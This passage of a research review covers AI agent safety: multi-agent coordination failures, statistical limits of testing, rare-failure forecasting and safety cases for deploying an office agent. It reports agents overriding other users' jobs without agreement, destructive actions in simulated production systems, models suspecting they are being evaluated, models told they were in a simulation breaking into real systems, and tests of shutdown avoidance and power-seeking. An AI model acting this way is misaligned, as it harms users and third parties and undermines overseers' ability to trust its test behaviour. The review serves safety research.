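| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, a group shares a food order or a booking, and one person has a particular request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often.

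The groups failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a good group score doesn't rule out harm to individual users.

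Timing was a large part of the problem with the shared orders. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent a message about the request, but in a third to a half of runs it completed the order before it had read the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule in the software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of these runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

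At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Stricter instructions raised the group's success rate to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's. These failures seem fixable, but each setting needed its own remedy, and someone had to find the problem first.

The comparison favours the single agent because it sees everyone's requests. People with competing interests may not want to share an agent, and often no one is in a position to appoint one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, organise the problem around this question of who is in charge. They distinguish three situations:

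- One organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them.
- Several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole.
- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

The safety lead that Srinivasan and colleagues propose fits the first situation. In the second, the organisations would have to agree on who appoints the lead and what the lead may change. In the third, protection has to come from the infrastructure, such as a booking site that won't accept an order while messages are unread. The framework shows who could act on each risk, but not how likely each risk is.

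### Could failures spread across society?

Ordinary software has already produced large common-cause failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. An update to a widely used agent could plausibly do something similar. In the closest documented accident with agents, which was much smaller, the faulty access check that Lovable's agent wrote ended up in more than 170 apps.

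There is less evidence that agents' mistakes would cascade from one organisation to the next. The experiments on teams and shared resources involved at most a few dozen agents at a time, and the fleet model uses an assumed branching ratio rather than a measured one. None of this work documents an accident that spread from agent to agent through many unconnected organisations.

According to the Associated Press, the US government and the affected companies said there was no evidence that several technology outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, though the outages looked to some people like such a cascade. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding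 of flights in 25 years.

AI may have contributed indirectly, without any agent making a mistake. Organisations are hurrying to repair security flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can themselves cause faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such repairs.

No society-wide agent failure has happened yet, but this is only weak evidence that one is unlikely. Agents have been in wide use for only a short time, and in the earlier example, where one day in 1,000 is bad, a developer would probably go a year without seeing anything unusual.

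## How much can testing and past use prove?

In the running example, agents that cause one irreversible loss per ten million tasks cause about one loss a day. Before a wide release, a developer could count losses in tests and early use to show that the rate is no higher than this. That takes tens of millions of tasks, and the result may not hold after a change to the model, its users or its tools.

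### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without an irreversible loss. If each task independently has a chance p of causing one, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, the record has to be so long that an agent with that failure rate would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small,

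n ≈ 3/p

This is the rule of three. After n clean tasks, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, provided the tasks are representative of real use. Showing a rate below one in ten million therefore takes 30 million clean tasks. With a million users who each give an agent ten tasks a day, the time this takes depends on how many of them have the new agent:

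| Share of users with the agent | Tasks per day | Time to reach 30 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 300 days |
| 10% | 1 million | 30 days |
| 100% | 10 million | 3 days |

The 1% release would take longer than many models stay current. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor in September. The 10% release would take only a month, but it would expose 100,000 people to an agent that nobody has yet shown to be safe enough.

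An agent that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 30 million tasks without a loss. Even an agent ten times safer has only a 74% chance. The developer needs about 47 million tasks in total to support the same claim after one loss, and about 63 million after two.

The 3/n bound also holds only if the developer finds out about every loss. If users notice and report only half of them, a record with no reported losses supports a bound of 6/n.

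Tasks from the same user don't fail independently, because many hazards depend on the user's set-up. For example, a user's tests may run on the live database. The 1% release has 10,000 users, who each give the agent 3,000 tasks in 300 days, so the developer sees 30 million tasks but only 10,000 set-ups. If none of these set-ups led to a loss, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would do so over such a period. Among a million users, there could still be up to about 300 losses. For such hazards, the developer learns more from a short release to many people than from a long release to a few.

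### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. US and European rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of an aircraft type, which means at most one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock.

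Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, argued that nobody could gain strong confidence in such a rate before an aircraft entered service. As Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) summarise the reasoning in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, engineers could not convincingly show that complex software had no faults. They also could not afford enough testing to show that the remaining faults would rarely cause a disaster, so a system could be less safe than the rules required and still pass every affordable test.

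Western aviation authorities require developers to follow recognised good practice, rather than to show statistically that their software is safe enough. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good development practice and also independent checks, including statistical testing. Such testing is feasible partly because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single system has to be extremely reliable.

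In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Road crashes kill 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take a few million miles without one.

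Strigini (2021) called RAND's result "not news" because Littlewood and Strigini had already made the general point in 1993. But Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the death rate rather than only bound it. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. In the running example, agents would cause 96 irreversible losses in 96 days of full use. Agents would therefore produce evidence much faster than cars do, but the developer could get this estimate only by letting the losses happen.

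Testing on known hazards requires far fewer trials. In the running example, one task in 10,000 contains a serious hazard, so to keep losses below one in ten million tasks, the agent must cause an irreversible loss in fewer than one in 1,000 of those hazardous tasks. The developer could show this with 3,000 hazardous trials that all end without such a loss, instead of 30 million ordinary tasks. But the trials would have to include the same hazards that users meet, in the same proportions, and the developer would have to know how often users meet them. Both requirements are harder to meet for an agent than for a self-driving car.

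### What Waymo's record shows

Ten years after RAND's report, Waymo has driven far enough to settle some of these questions for its own service. Its published safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Over the same distance in the same areas, average human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo's cars were in about three, or 95% fewer. They were also in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone.

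This is strong evidence because serious crashes are common enough to measure their rate. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that Waymo's rate was lower. Deaths are much rarer, and Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. RAND's 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths, and even then would show only that the cars are no worse than the national average.

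Waymo partly filled this gap by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Like the ROGUE-AI replications of agent incidents, such tests show how a system handles dangers that have already hurt someone, but they can't reveal new ones.

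Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because it operates in cities it chooses, where police records show how often people crash. It adjusts these figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The cars' sensors detect collisions, and US rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury figures to compensate.

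The setting also limits the conclusion. The results leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. Waymo made the comparison itself, but its crash reports are public, and journals have reviewed its methods. A good average doesn't rule out a particular fault, such as the one that led Waymo's taxis to pass stopped school buses.

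The data also combine many software versions, so if the newest version were worse, the total could take months to show it. Waymo therefore doesn't use its crash record to decide whether a release is safe enough. Before each release, it tests the new version against criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the service is run. Its safety case explains why meeting these criteria should leave no unreasonable risk. After the release, the company checks whether the cars perform as the approval assumed, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). A good crash record is then evidence that the approval process works, and so some reason to trust its next decision.

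### Expanding a release step by step

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which a developer needs evidence of safety to justify large-scale use, but only large-scale use can provide enough of it. The usual solution is to start small and expand as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast a developer can expand this way.

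Bayesian inference starts from how likely the assessor thought each failure rate was beforehand (the prior) and updates this as evidence comes in. The result is the probability that the system is safe enough. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains how this differs from the rule of three, which gives only how rarely an unsafe system would pass the test. Good prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. Someone who was already 90% confident that a car was 100 times safer than RAND's target would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

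Normally the assessor has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend and assumes the worst about the rest. In the simplest version, they state only P, their prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got through its past operation without an accident anyway. After a clean record, the chance of no accident in a further period k times as long is then

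(P + (1 − P) x^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. If P is 0.9 and k is 5, that value is about 0.69 and the answer is 94%. This worst case represents a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

For 95% confidence that no accident will happen, Bishop and colleagues get these values:

| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Further use supported, as a multiple of the clean record |
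|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 93% | 10 |
| 95% | 100 |

In the last row, nearly all of the confidence comes from what the assessor believed beforehand, and the clean record adds almost nothing.

Suppose an assessor is 92% confident that an agent can't cause a certain kind of accident. If the developer releases it to 1% of users for 30 days and it performs three million tasks without such an accident, that record supports another 15 million tasks. The agent would perform those in 15 days if released to 10% of users, or in a day and a half if released to everyone. If the developer chooses 10% and nothing goes wrong, the record grows to 18 million tasks and supports another 90 million, or nine days of full use. A developer who expands too quickly uses up the supported tasks before anyone has had time to study the results.

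The method has three main weaknesses when applied to agents:

- The prior may be wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention two expensively developed and tested systems: early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.
- Few people could be 92% confident that a general-purpose agent will never lose a file. They might be that confident about a narrower claim, for example that an agent without permission to touch old versions can't delete them. A weaker version of the method assumes only that the failure rate is probably below some small bound, but treats the rate as if it were equal to that bound. If the bound is one in 100 million tasks, then at ten million tasks a day the method can never give more than about a 50% chance of a week without an accident, however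 long the clean record gets.
- A single accident removes all the confidence the method provides. This is reasonable for an accident that should never happen, but not for small losses, which will happen occasionally even with a good agent. Once there are many of these, the developer can simply measure the rate.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same and that failures are independent. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions can be realistic for a self-moving crane in a factory. For cars on public roads, they hold only for short periods between upgrades, and general-purpose agents are more like the cars than the crane.

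### Forecasting failures that tests haven't found

The methods so far count a task as clean even if the agent nearly caused harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes these near misses into account. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000, so a single trial will probably look safe even though the chance of a harmful answer is one in 1,000. The paper estimates this chance, p, for every request in a test set, then uses the highest values to forecast the highest p in a much larger set of requests.

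They first convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then among the riskiest requests the relationship is often close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n requests should be near the score that one request in n exceeds, where S is 1/n. Solving for the score gives

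forecast highest score = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

On this line, each tenfold increase in requests raises the score by the same amount, which multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again at each step:

| Share of requests | Chance of a harmful answer is at least |
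|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have found no harmful answers. Yet by this forecast, the riskiest of 100,000 requests would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), which suggests some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

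They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model may act differently when it has tools than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

Neither test involved an agent deleting files or spending money. To forecast such accidents, a developer would have to run each task many times in a safe copy of a user's computer. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request, and repeating a 50-action agent task that many times would take far more computation. The method also forecasts only how likely a behaviour is, not how much damage it does.

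Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word when given real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They trace these forecast errors to three sources. First, the highest scores in a small test are partly luck, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Second, the true relationship may curve away from the straight line, in either direction. Third, a rare kind of input may appear in wide use but not in the test, which makes the forecast too low. For an agent, this could be a folder of pointers to working files. If no test task contains one, the scores on ordinary folders may be no help in predicting how the agent will handle it.

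Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for wide use. They then adjust the model to reduce the gap between the forecast from the small set and the worst results in the large one. They tried this in two main experiments, each with a rare and risky kind of task that the small set usually lacked:

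- A language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only tried to make leaks less likely. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.
- A simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance (15). After a further correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26.

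On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model very little cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

Training a model on a measurement of its own safety can improve the measurement without making the model safer. In one run without the usual safeguards, the password forecast became more accurate while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block changes that would raise the risk, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training. In one such check, they sampled 8,064 longer responses from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388 responses, and the trained model in none.

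The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have, and none of the models worked with real files or accounts. The training also requires a large sample of the rare tasks, so it can help with hazards a developer knows about but can't include in every test, but it helps much less with hazards nobody has thought of.

### When past evidence stops applying

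All of these methods assume that future tasks will resemble past ones. Small differences between them matter more as use grows. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the number of tasks is large enough, two sets of tasks can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases.

An agent's clean record with early users, who are often programmers with good backups, could make wider use look safer than it is. Past records are also less useful when agents get new tools, since a record from agents that could only read email is weak evidence about agents that can send it.

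Safety evidence from one setting can keep some value in another if the new setting is probably no more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, take the example of a self-driving car that has operated safely through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, they find that 1,000 failure-free trials in winter are worth about 120 in summer, and that each further winter trial adds less. An agent that moves from programmers to the general public is more like a car that moves from summer to winter, so its developer could not make the same assumption.

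Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work, but updates may be the bigger problem for agents. Bishop and colleagues note that a developer could reuse evidence from an old version if it showed convincingly that the new version is at least as safe. But a newer model is not always safer, as the comparison of Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview showed. A developer can quickly repeat 3,000 trials with known hazards on every new model, but not the 30 million tasks of ordinary use that are a better test for unknown hazards.

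Running more tests also doesn't help if a model behaves differently whenever it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the suspicion improved the model's behavior, but a developer can't easily rule that out. Records of real use largely avoid this problem, but a model may still mistake a real task for a test and take less care. This may have happened when Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems.

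## What would a safety case for broad deployment have to show?

Developers can use tests and usage records to bound how often an agent fails, but they also have to decide which failures count, how many are tolerable and where the bound should hold. In the running example, a company wants to offer an office and coding agent to a million users, who will each give it ten tasks a day. All figures for this agent are invented.

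### The top claim and its operating context

The company could make this claim:

> Over the next three months, the agent will cause fewer than one serious loss per ten million tasks. Fewer than one in ten of these losses will fall on third parties. The chance that any single cause will do more than $10 million of damage is below 1 in 100.

A serious loss here is irreversible harm that injures somebody or costs them at least $1,000, and the average loss is $10,000. The agents carry out about 900 million tasks in three months, so the claim allows about 90 serious losses, costing $900,000 in total. Losses from any single cause need their own limit, because the risk of a rare failure that causes many losses at once may not show up in most quarters' counts.

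The claim covers one specific configuration of model, harness, tools and permissions. It must also specify an operating context. For example, the agent might edit documents and code in cloud folders that keep old versions for 30 days, spend up to $50 per task, send emails only with the user's approval, and have no access to medical or industrial systems.

Robot makers already know how hard it is to choose the right level of detail for such a description. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write safety cases for autonomous systems such as delivery robots and self-driving cars. A description of an office that mentions only "walls" leaves out translucent walls, which a laser sensor may not detect. A description of an agent's surroundings that mentions only "folders" would also leave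 out folders that are really pointers to files elsewhere. But a description that includes every such detail soon has more combinations than anyone can analyse.

Under SACE, the developer has to argue that the system is safe inside its operating context and remains safe outside it. For example, a farm robot that can handle rain but not snow may not detect when sleet has become snow. The developer has to show that the system detects the boundary in time, often by working to a stricter limit than the real one, and that it has a low-risk way to behave beyond it. The office agent could treat every folder as outside its operating context until software confirms that old versions exist. Stopping is not always low-risk, because an agent that stops mid-job may leave a database half changed.

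Hawkins and colleagues cover single systems before release, and they assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". For an office agent, nobody has.

### How many serious losses are tolerable?

British safety regulation is based on the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it once the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the improvement.

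At one serious loss a day, the office agent does $3.65 million of damage a year. Suppose a 48-hour delay on permanent deletions would cost $4 million a year and prevent 80% of the losses, saving $2.9 million. The cost exceeds the saving, but not grossly, so the company should introduce the delay. Paying people to check every risky action might prevent 90% of the losses but cost $300 million a year, about 90 times the saving, and the company could reasonably decline. With the delay, the agent would cause about one loss per 50 million tasks, so by this standard the original target of one per ten million was too lenient. But ALARP itself sets no upper limit on risk, so it would permit a very dangerous agent if every safeguard were expensive.

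The company could instead promise that the agent will do no more harm than the people who would otherwise have done the work. This promise is easy to explain, but the company lacks the figures to check it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies, mostly about AI, and found that claims of being "no worse than" a baseline often came without any account of whether the baseline was safe. People may also tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a person doing the same job.

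A third standard is that the benefits should outweigh the harm. If each task saves its user $2 worth of time, the agent produces $20 million of benefits a day, which is 2,000 times the cost of one serious loss. This standard alone would allow almost 2,000 serious losses a day, or one per 5,000 tasks. If all of those losses fell on users, about half of users would suffer at least one each year.

Adding up benefits and harms also hides who gets which. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a safety case should begin with an ethical argument and connect it to arguments about the whole system and the AI model inside it. The developer would have to argue that benefits and risks are fairly distributed among everyone affected, and that no group bears risk without any benefit. The people who came to collect rental cars after the PocketOS deletion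 came close to bearing risk without benefit, because any benefit to them, such as better booking software, was indirect.

ALARP seems the most workable of the three standards because a company can estimate what its own safeguards cost. But it needs fixed upper limits for users and for third parties, so the top claim limits third-party losses separately, to about nine per quarter.

### Dividing the claim

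The top claim is too broad to test directly, so the company divides it into seven sub-claims:

1. The company has searched systematically for hazards, and serious ones occur in no more than one task in 10,000.
2. The agent makes a harmful error in fewer than one in 500 of the tasks that contain a serious hazard.
3. Permissions and recovery prevent lasting harm from at least half of these errors.
4. The chance that a single cause does more than $10 million of damage is below 1 in 100.
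5. Third parties suffer fewer than one in ten of the serious losses.
6. If losses run at twice the permitted rate, monitoring will probably reveal it within ten days.
7. The company withdraws or renews the case when the model, the tools or the way people use the agent changes.

Multiplying the figures in the first three gives 1/10,000 × 1/500 × 1/2, or one in ten million. This leaves no room for hazards the search missed, so at least one of the figures has to be lower in practice.

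Reviewers can use Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2021, to check whether the sub-claims support the top claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers apply it. They check that each step of the argument is logically valid and that the evidence supports it, and they search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong). They then record the doubts that remain and judge whether the decision is acceptable despite them. Every step needs a side-claim explaining why it is justified. One side-claim here would be that the seven sub-claims together leave nothing out.

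If the company is 95% confident in each of the seven sub-claims and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 70% confident that all seven are true. To be 95% confident that all seven are true, it needs to be about 99.3% confident in each.

The sub-claims also need different kinds of reasoning, which Lee and colleagues set out in a taxonomy of claims, arguments and evidence. The company can deduce from the agent's permissions that it can't delete old versions. It needs statistics to bound the error rate. After an accident, it has to infer the most likely cause and then test whether removing that cause prevents a repeat. It could also argue by analogy from an earlier agent with a good record, but this argument is weaker the more the two agents differ. The evidence can include tests, comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, records of use and studies of the model's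 internal workings.

### The search for hazards

In many agent accidents, no component broke. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits such accidents because it treats safety as a control problem. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then list the commands that each person or program in the system can give and ask when each would be unsafe. For each unsafe command, they write a constraint that the design must enforce.

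A command can be unsafe in four ways. Here they are for an agent that is replacing an old copy of a folder with a new one:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | It clears a folder that contains pointers to working files | Deletion never follows pointers out of the folder |
| The agent doesn't give it when it should | It makes no backup before the change | The software makes a backup automatically |
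| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It deletes the old copy before the new one is complete | Deletion waits until a check of the new copy succeeds |
| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | An outage interrupts the copying halfway | An interrupted job restores the original state |

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers analyse hazards. It treats the language model, the software that checks the model's output and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis found hazards such as the tool emailing a report that still contained known errors. This suggests that STPA can work for software built around a language model, but the tool does only one job, while users can ask the office agent for almost anything.

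SACE adds the system's perception of its situation to the analysis. For each decision, analysts combine the real situation, the perceived situation, and each action the system could take. This also reveals dangers from excessive caution. A self-driving car that stops for a cyclist who isn't there may cause a rear-end collision, and an agent that wrongly detects a fault in a payment system might stop everyone's wages from being paid.

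The company can't prove that its search found every hazard, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street. But the company can estimate how much it missed by comparing its finished list with accidents that become public afterwards. If 90 of the next 100 involve hazards on the list, the search missed the hazards behind about 10% of public accidents. The company could do a rough version of this check now with the existing incident collections. It could also have software count recognisable hazards, such as pointers and missing backups, in early users' folders.

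This sub-claim could still fail if new users bring hazards that past users did not. Barrett and colleagues add that long-term work with an agent may change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee, and they doubt that more evidence could rule this out.

### Errors, permissions and recovery

For hazards on the list, 1,500 representative trials without a harmful error would support the limit of one in 500, or 0.2%. A company could run that many trials, but published results don't show that agents would pass. Even Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the limit, with a 0.3% rate of destructive actions on Anthropic's simulated production system.

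Barrett and colleagues weigh evidence using confirmation theory, in which a result supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A clean test record is therefore weak evidence of safety, however many trials it contains, if the model would behave well in tests whether or not it was safe in ordinary use.

The sub-claim about permissions and recovery is the easiest to support. The company can rely on withheld permissions and trial deletions, as in the miniature safety case for a document editor. Lee and colleagues distinguish between limits that software imposes from outside the model and limits that come from the model itself, such as a trained tendency to refuse. The company should count only the outside limits toward this sub-claim, because the model's own caution already lowers the error rate and counting it again would make the agent look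 safer than it is.

The company can produce this evidence today for folders on its own servers, but it usually can't tell whether users' own computers have working backups. The sub-claim fails if many users give the agent more access than the operating context allows, or if most serious errors are ones that no backup can reverse, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

### Common causes and third parties

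By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 quarters, or 75 years, without a $10 million event to show from experience alone that the chance of one is below 1 in 100 per quarter. It therefore has to base its case on limits to the damage. Suppose one in ten users who receive a faulty update lose $10,000 each. If the company releases each update to 1% of users first, the fault reaches 10,000 people and does $10 million of damage, exactly the limit. A first release to 0.1% would keep the damage to $1 million, provided the company notices the fault before releasing the update more widely.

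The company can already produce records of staged updates, and it can rehearse stopping every agent at once and restoring thousands of accounts in the same week. Staging doesn't protect against a trigger that reaches all users together, such as a particular date, and this is the defeater most likely to invalidate the sub-claim. Habli and colleagues point out that a dangerous capability in a general-purpose model can be a common cause of failure, because it is a problem whatever people use the model for. Other firms' agents may run on the same model and fail on the same day, and the company can't limit the damage they do.

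A safety case can show that third parties suffer few of the losses only if it identifies who they are. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider people and things that have no part in a robot's task but may cross its path. For an agent, these include the owner of a website where it submits a form and the customers whose bookings are in a database it repairs. The company can require a delay or an approval before the agent changes anything that belongs to someone else, and can test whether its software recognises such actions.

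There is almost no evidence about actual harm to third parties. Those harmed may not know that an agent was involved, and they have no account with the company through which to complain. If users report their losses and third parties don't, third parties will account for a small share of the harm in the company's records even when their true share is large. The company could reduce this problem by marking its agents' emails, forms and database changes so that anyone harmed can trace them, and by accepting reports from the public.

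### Monitoring and renewal

At the permitted rate, the company should expect ten serious losses in ten days. It would see 16 or more only about 5% of the time, so it could set an alarm at 16. If the true rate were twice the permitted rate, the count would have an 84% chance of reaching 16 within ten days.

This assumes that the company hears about every loss. If it hears about only half, it should expect five reports in ten days and might set the alarm at ten. It would then notice a doubling only 54% of the time. Unreported harm is therefore the main threat to this sub-claim. Research on safety cases has also paid little attention to the problem. At most 10% of the studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues connected their claims to monitoring after release.

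A safety case for an agent also goes out of date quickly. Barrett and colleagues suggest that when a coding agent's model version, surrounding software or permissions change, it should lose the right to add code and only propose changes until the new configuration passes its tests. The office agent could likewise go back to proposing actions for approval. The company can already repeat its hazard trials for every update, but it can't repeat its record of ordinary use.

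Some changes don't appear in the company's release records. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may alter a model without telling the firms that use it. The mix of users may also change. The company therefore has to monitor whether use still fits the operating context, as well as count losses.

### Do safety cases suit AI agents?

Engineers developed safety cases for systems that follow a specification and stay fixed after approval. Lee and colleagues explain that AI fits this pattern badly because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and its behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and tools. Developers also often have no agreed right answer to score it against. A developer writing a safety case therefore knows less about the hazards than an aircraft maker would. Lee and colleagues propose keeping safety cases, but making their claims conditional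 and stating in advance which changes require new evidence.

Another objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they worsen people's judgement, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case, after which testing can stop.

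Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms apply more to how AI researchers have used safety cases than to the method itself. Many AI safety cases are written once the model is finished and rest on testers having found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, rather than because it passed its tests. In established practice, the search for hazards starts with the first design, and assessment continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers leave out these practices, the long use of safety cases in other industries gives no reason to rely on safety cases for AI.

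This answers the worry that testing will stop, but is less convincing about bias. Established practice has produced bad safety cases too. Habli and colleagues cite the review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming a paper exercise.

As countermeasures, Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers should ask whether the argument holds together only because somebody left out awkward facts or narrowed the system boundary. The office agent's case would fail this check if it covered only cloud folders while most users worked on their own computers. The person who decides on the release should also be able to explain the case without help and predict what would follow if a piece of evidence turned out to be weak. Barrett and colleagues designed exercises to test this but have not yet tried them on decision-makers,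 so nobody knows how well they work.

Without a safety case, the company would still have to decide whether to release the agent, but its assumptions would be harder to see. For instance, a list of good test scores would not show that the company has almost no evidence about how the agent affects third parties. Safety cases also work better for accidents than for catastrophes in one respect, because small losses happen often enough for the company to count them.

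### Why the deploying company needs a component case

A company that deploys an agent may not have developed the underlying model. The company can set permissions and keep backups, but it can't see how the model was trained or what went wrong for other customers. Makers of parts for cars and railways are in a position similar to the model developer's. They often don't know which product a part will end up in, so they supply a component case, which states what is safe about the part and under what conditions.

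Barrett and colleagues explored what happens without a suitable component case. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the problem, playing the roles of safety expert and decision-maker.

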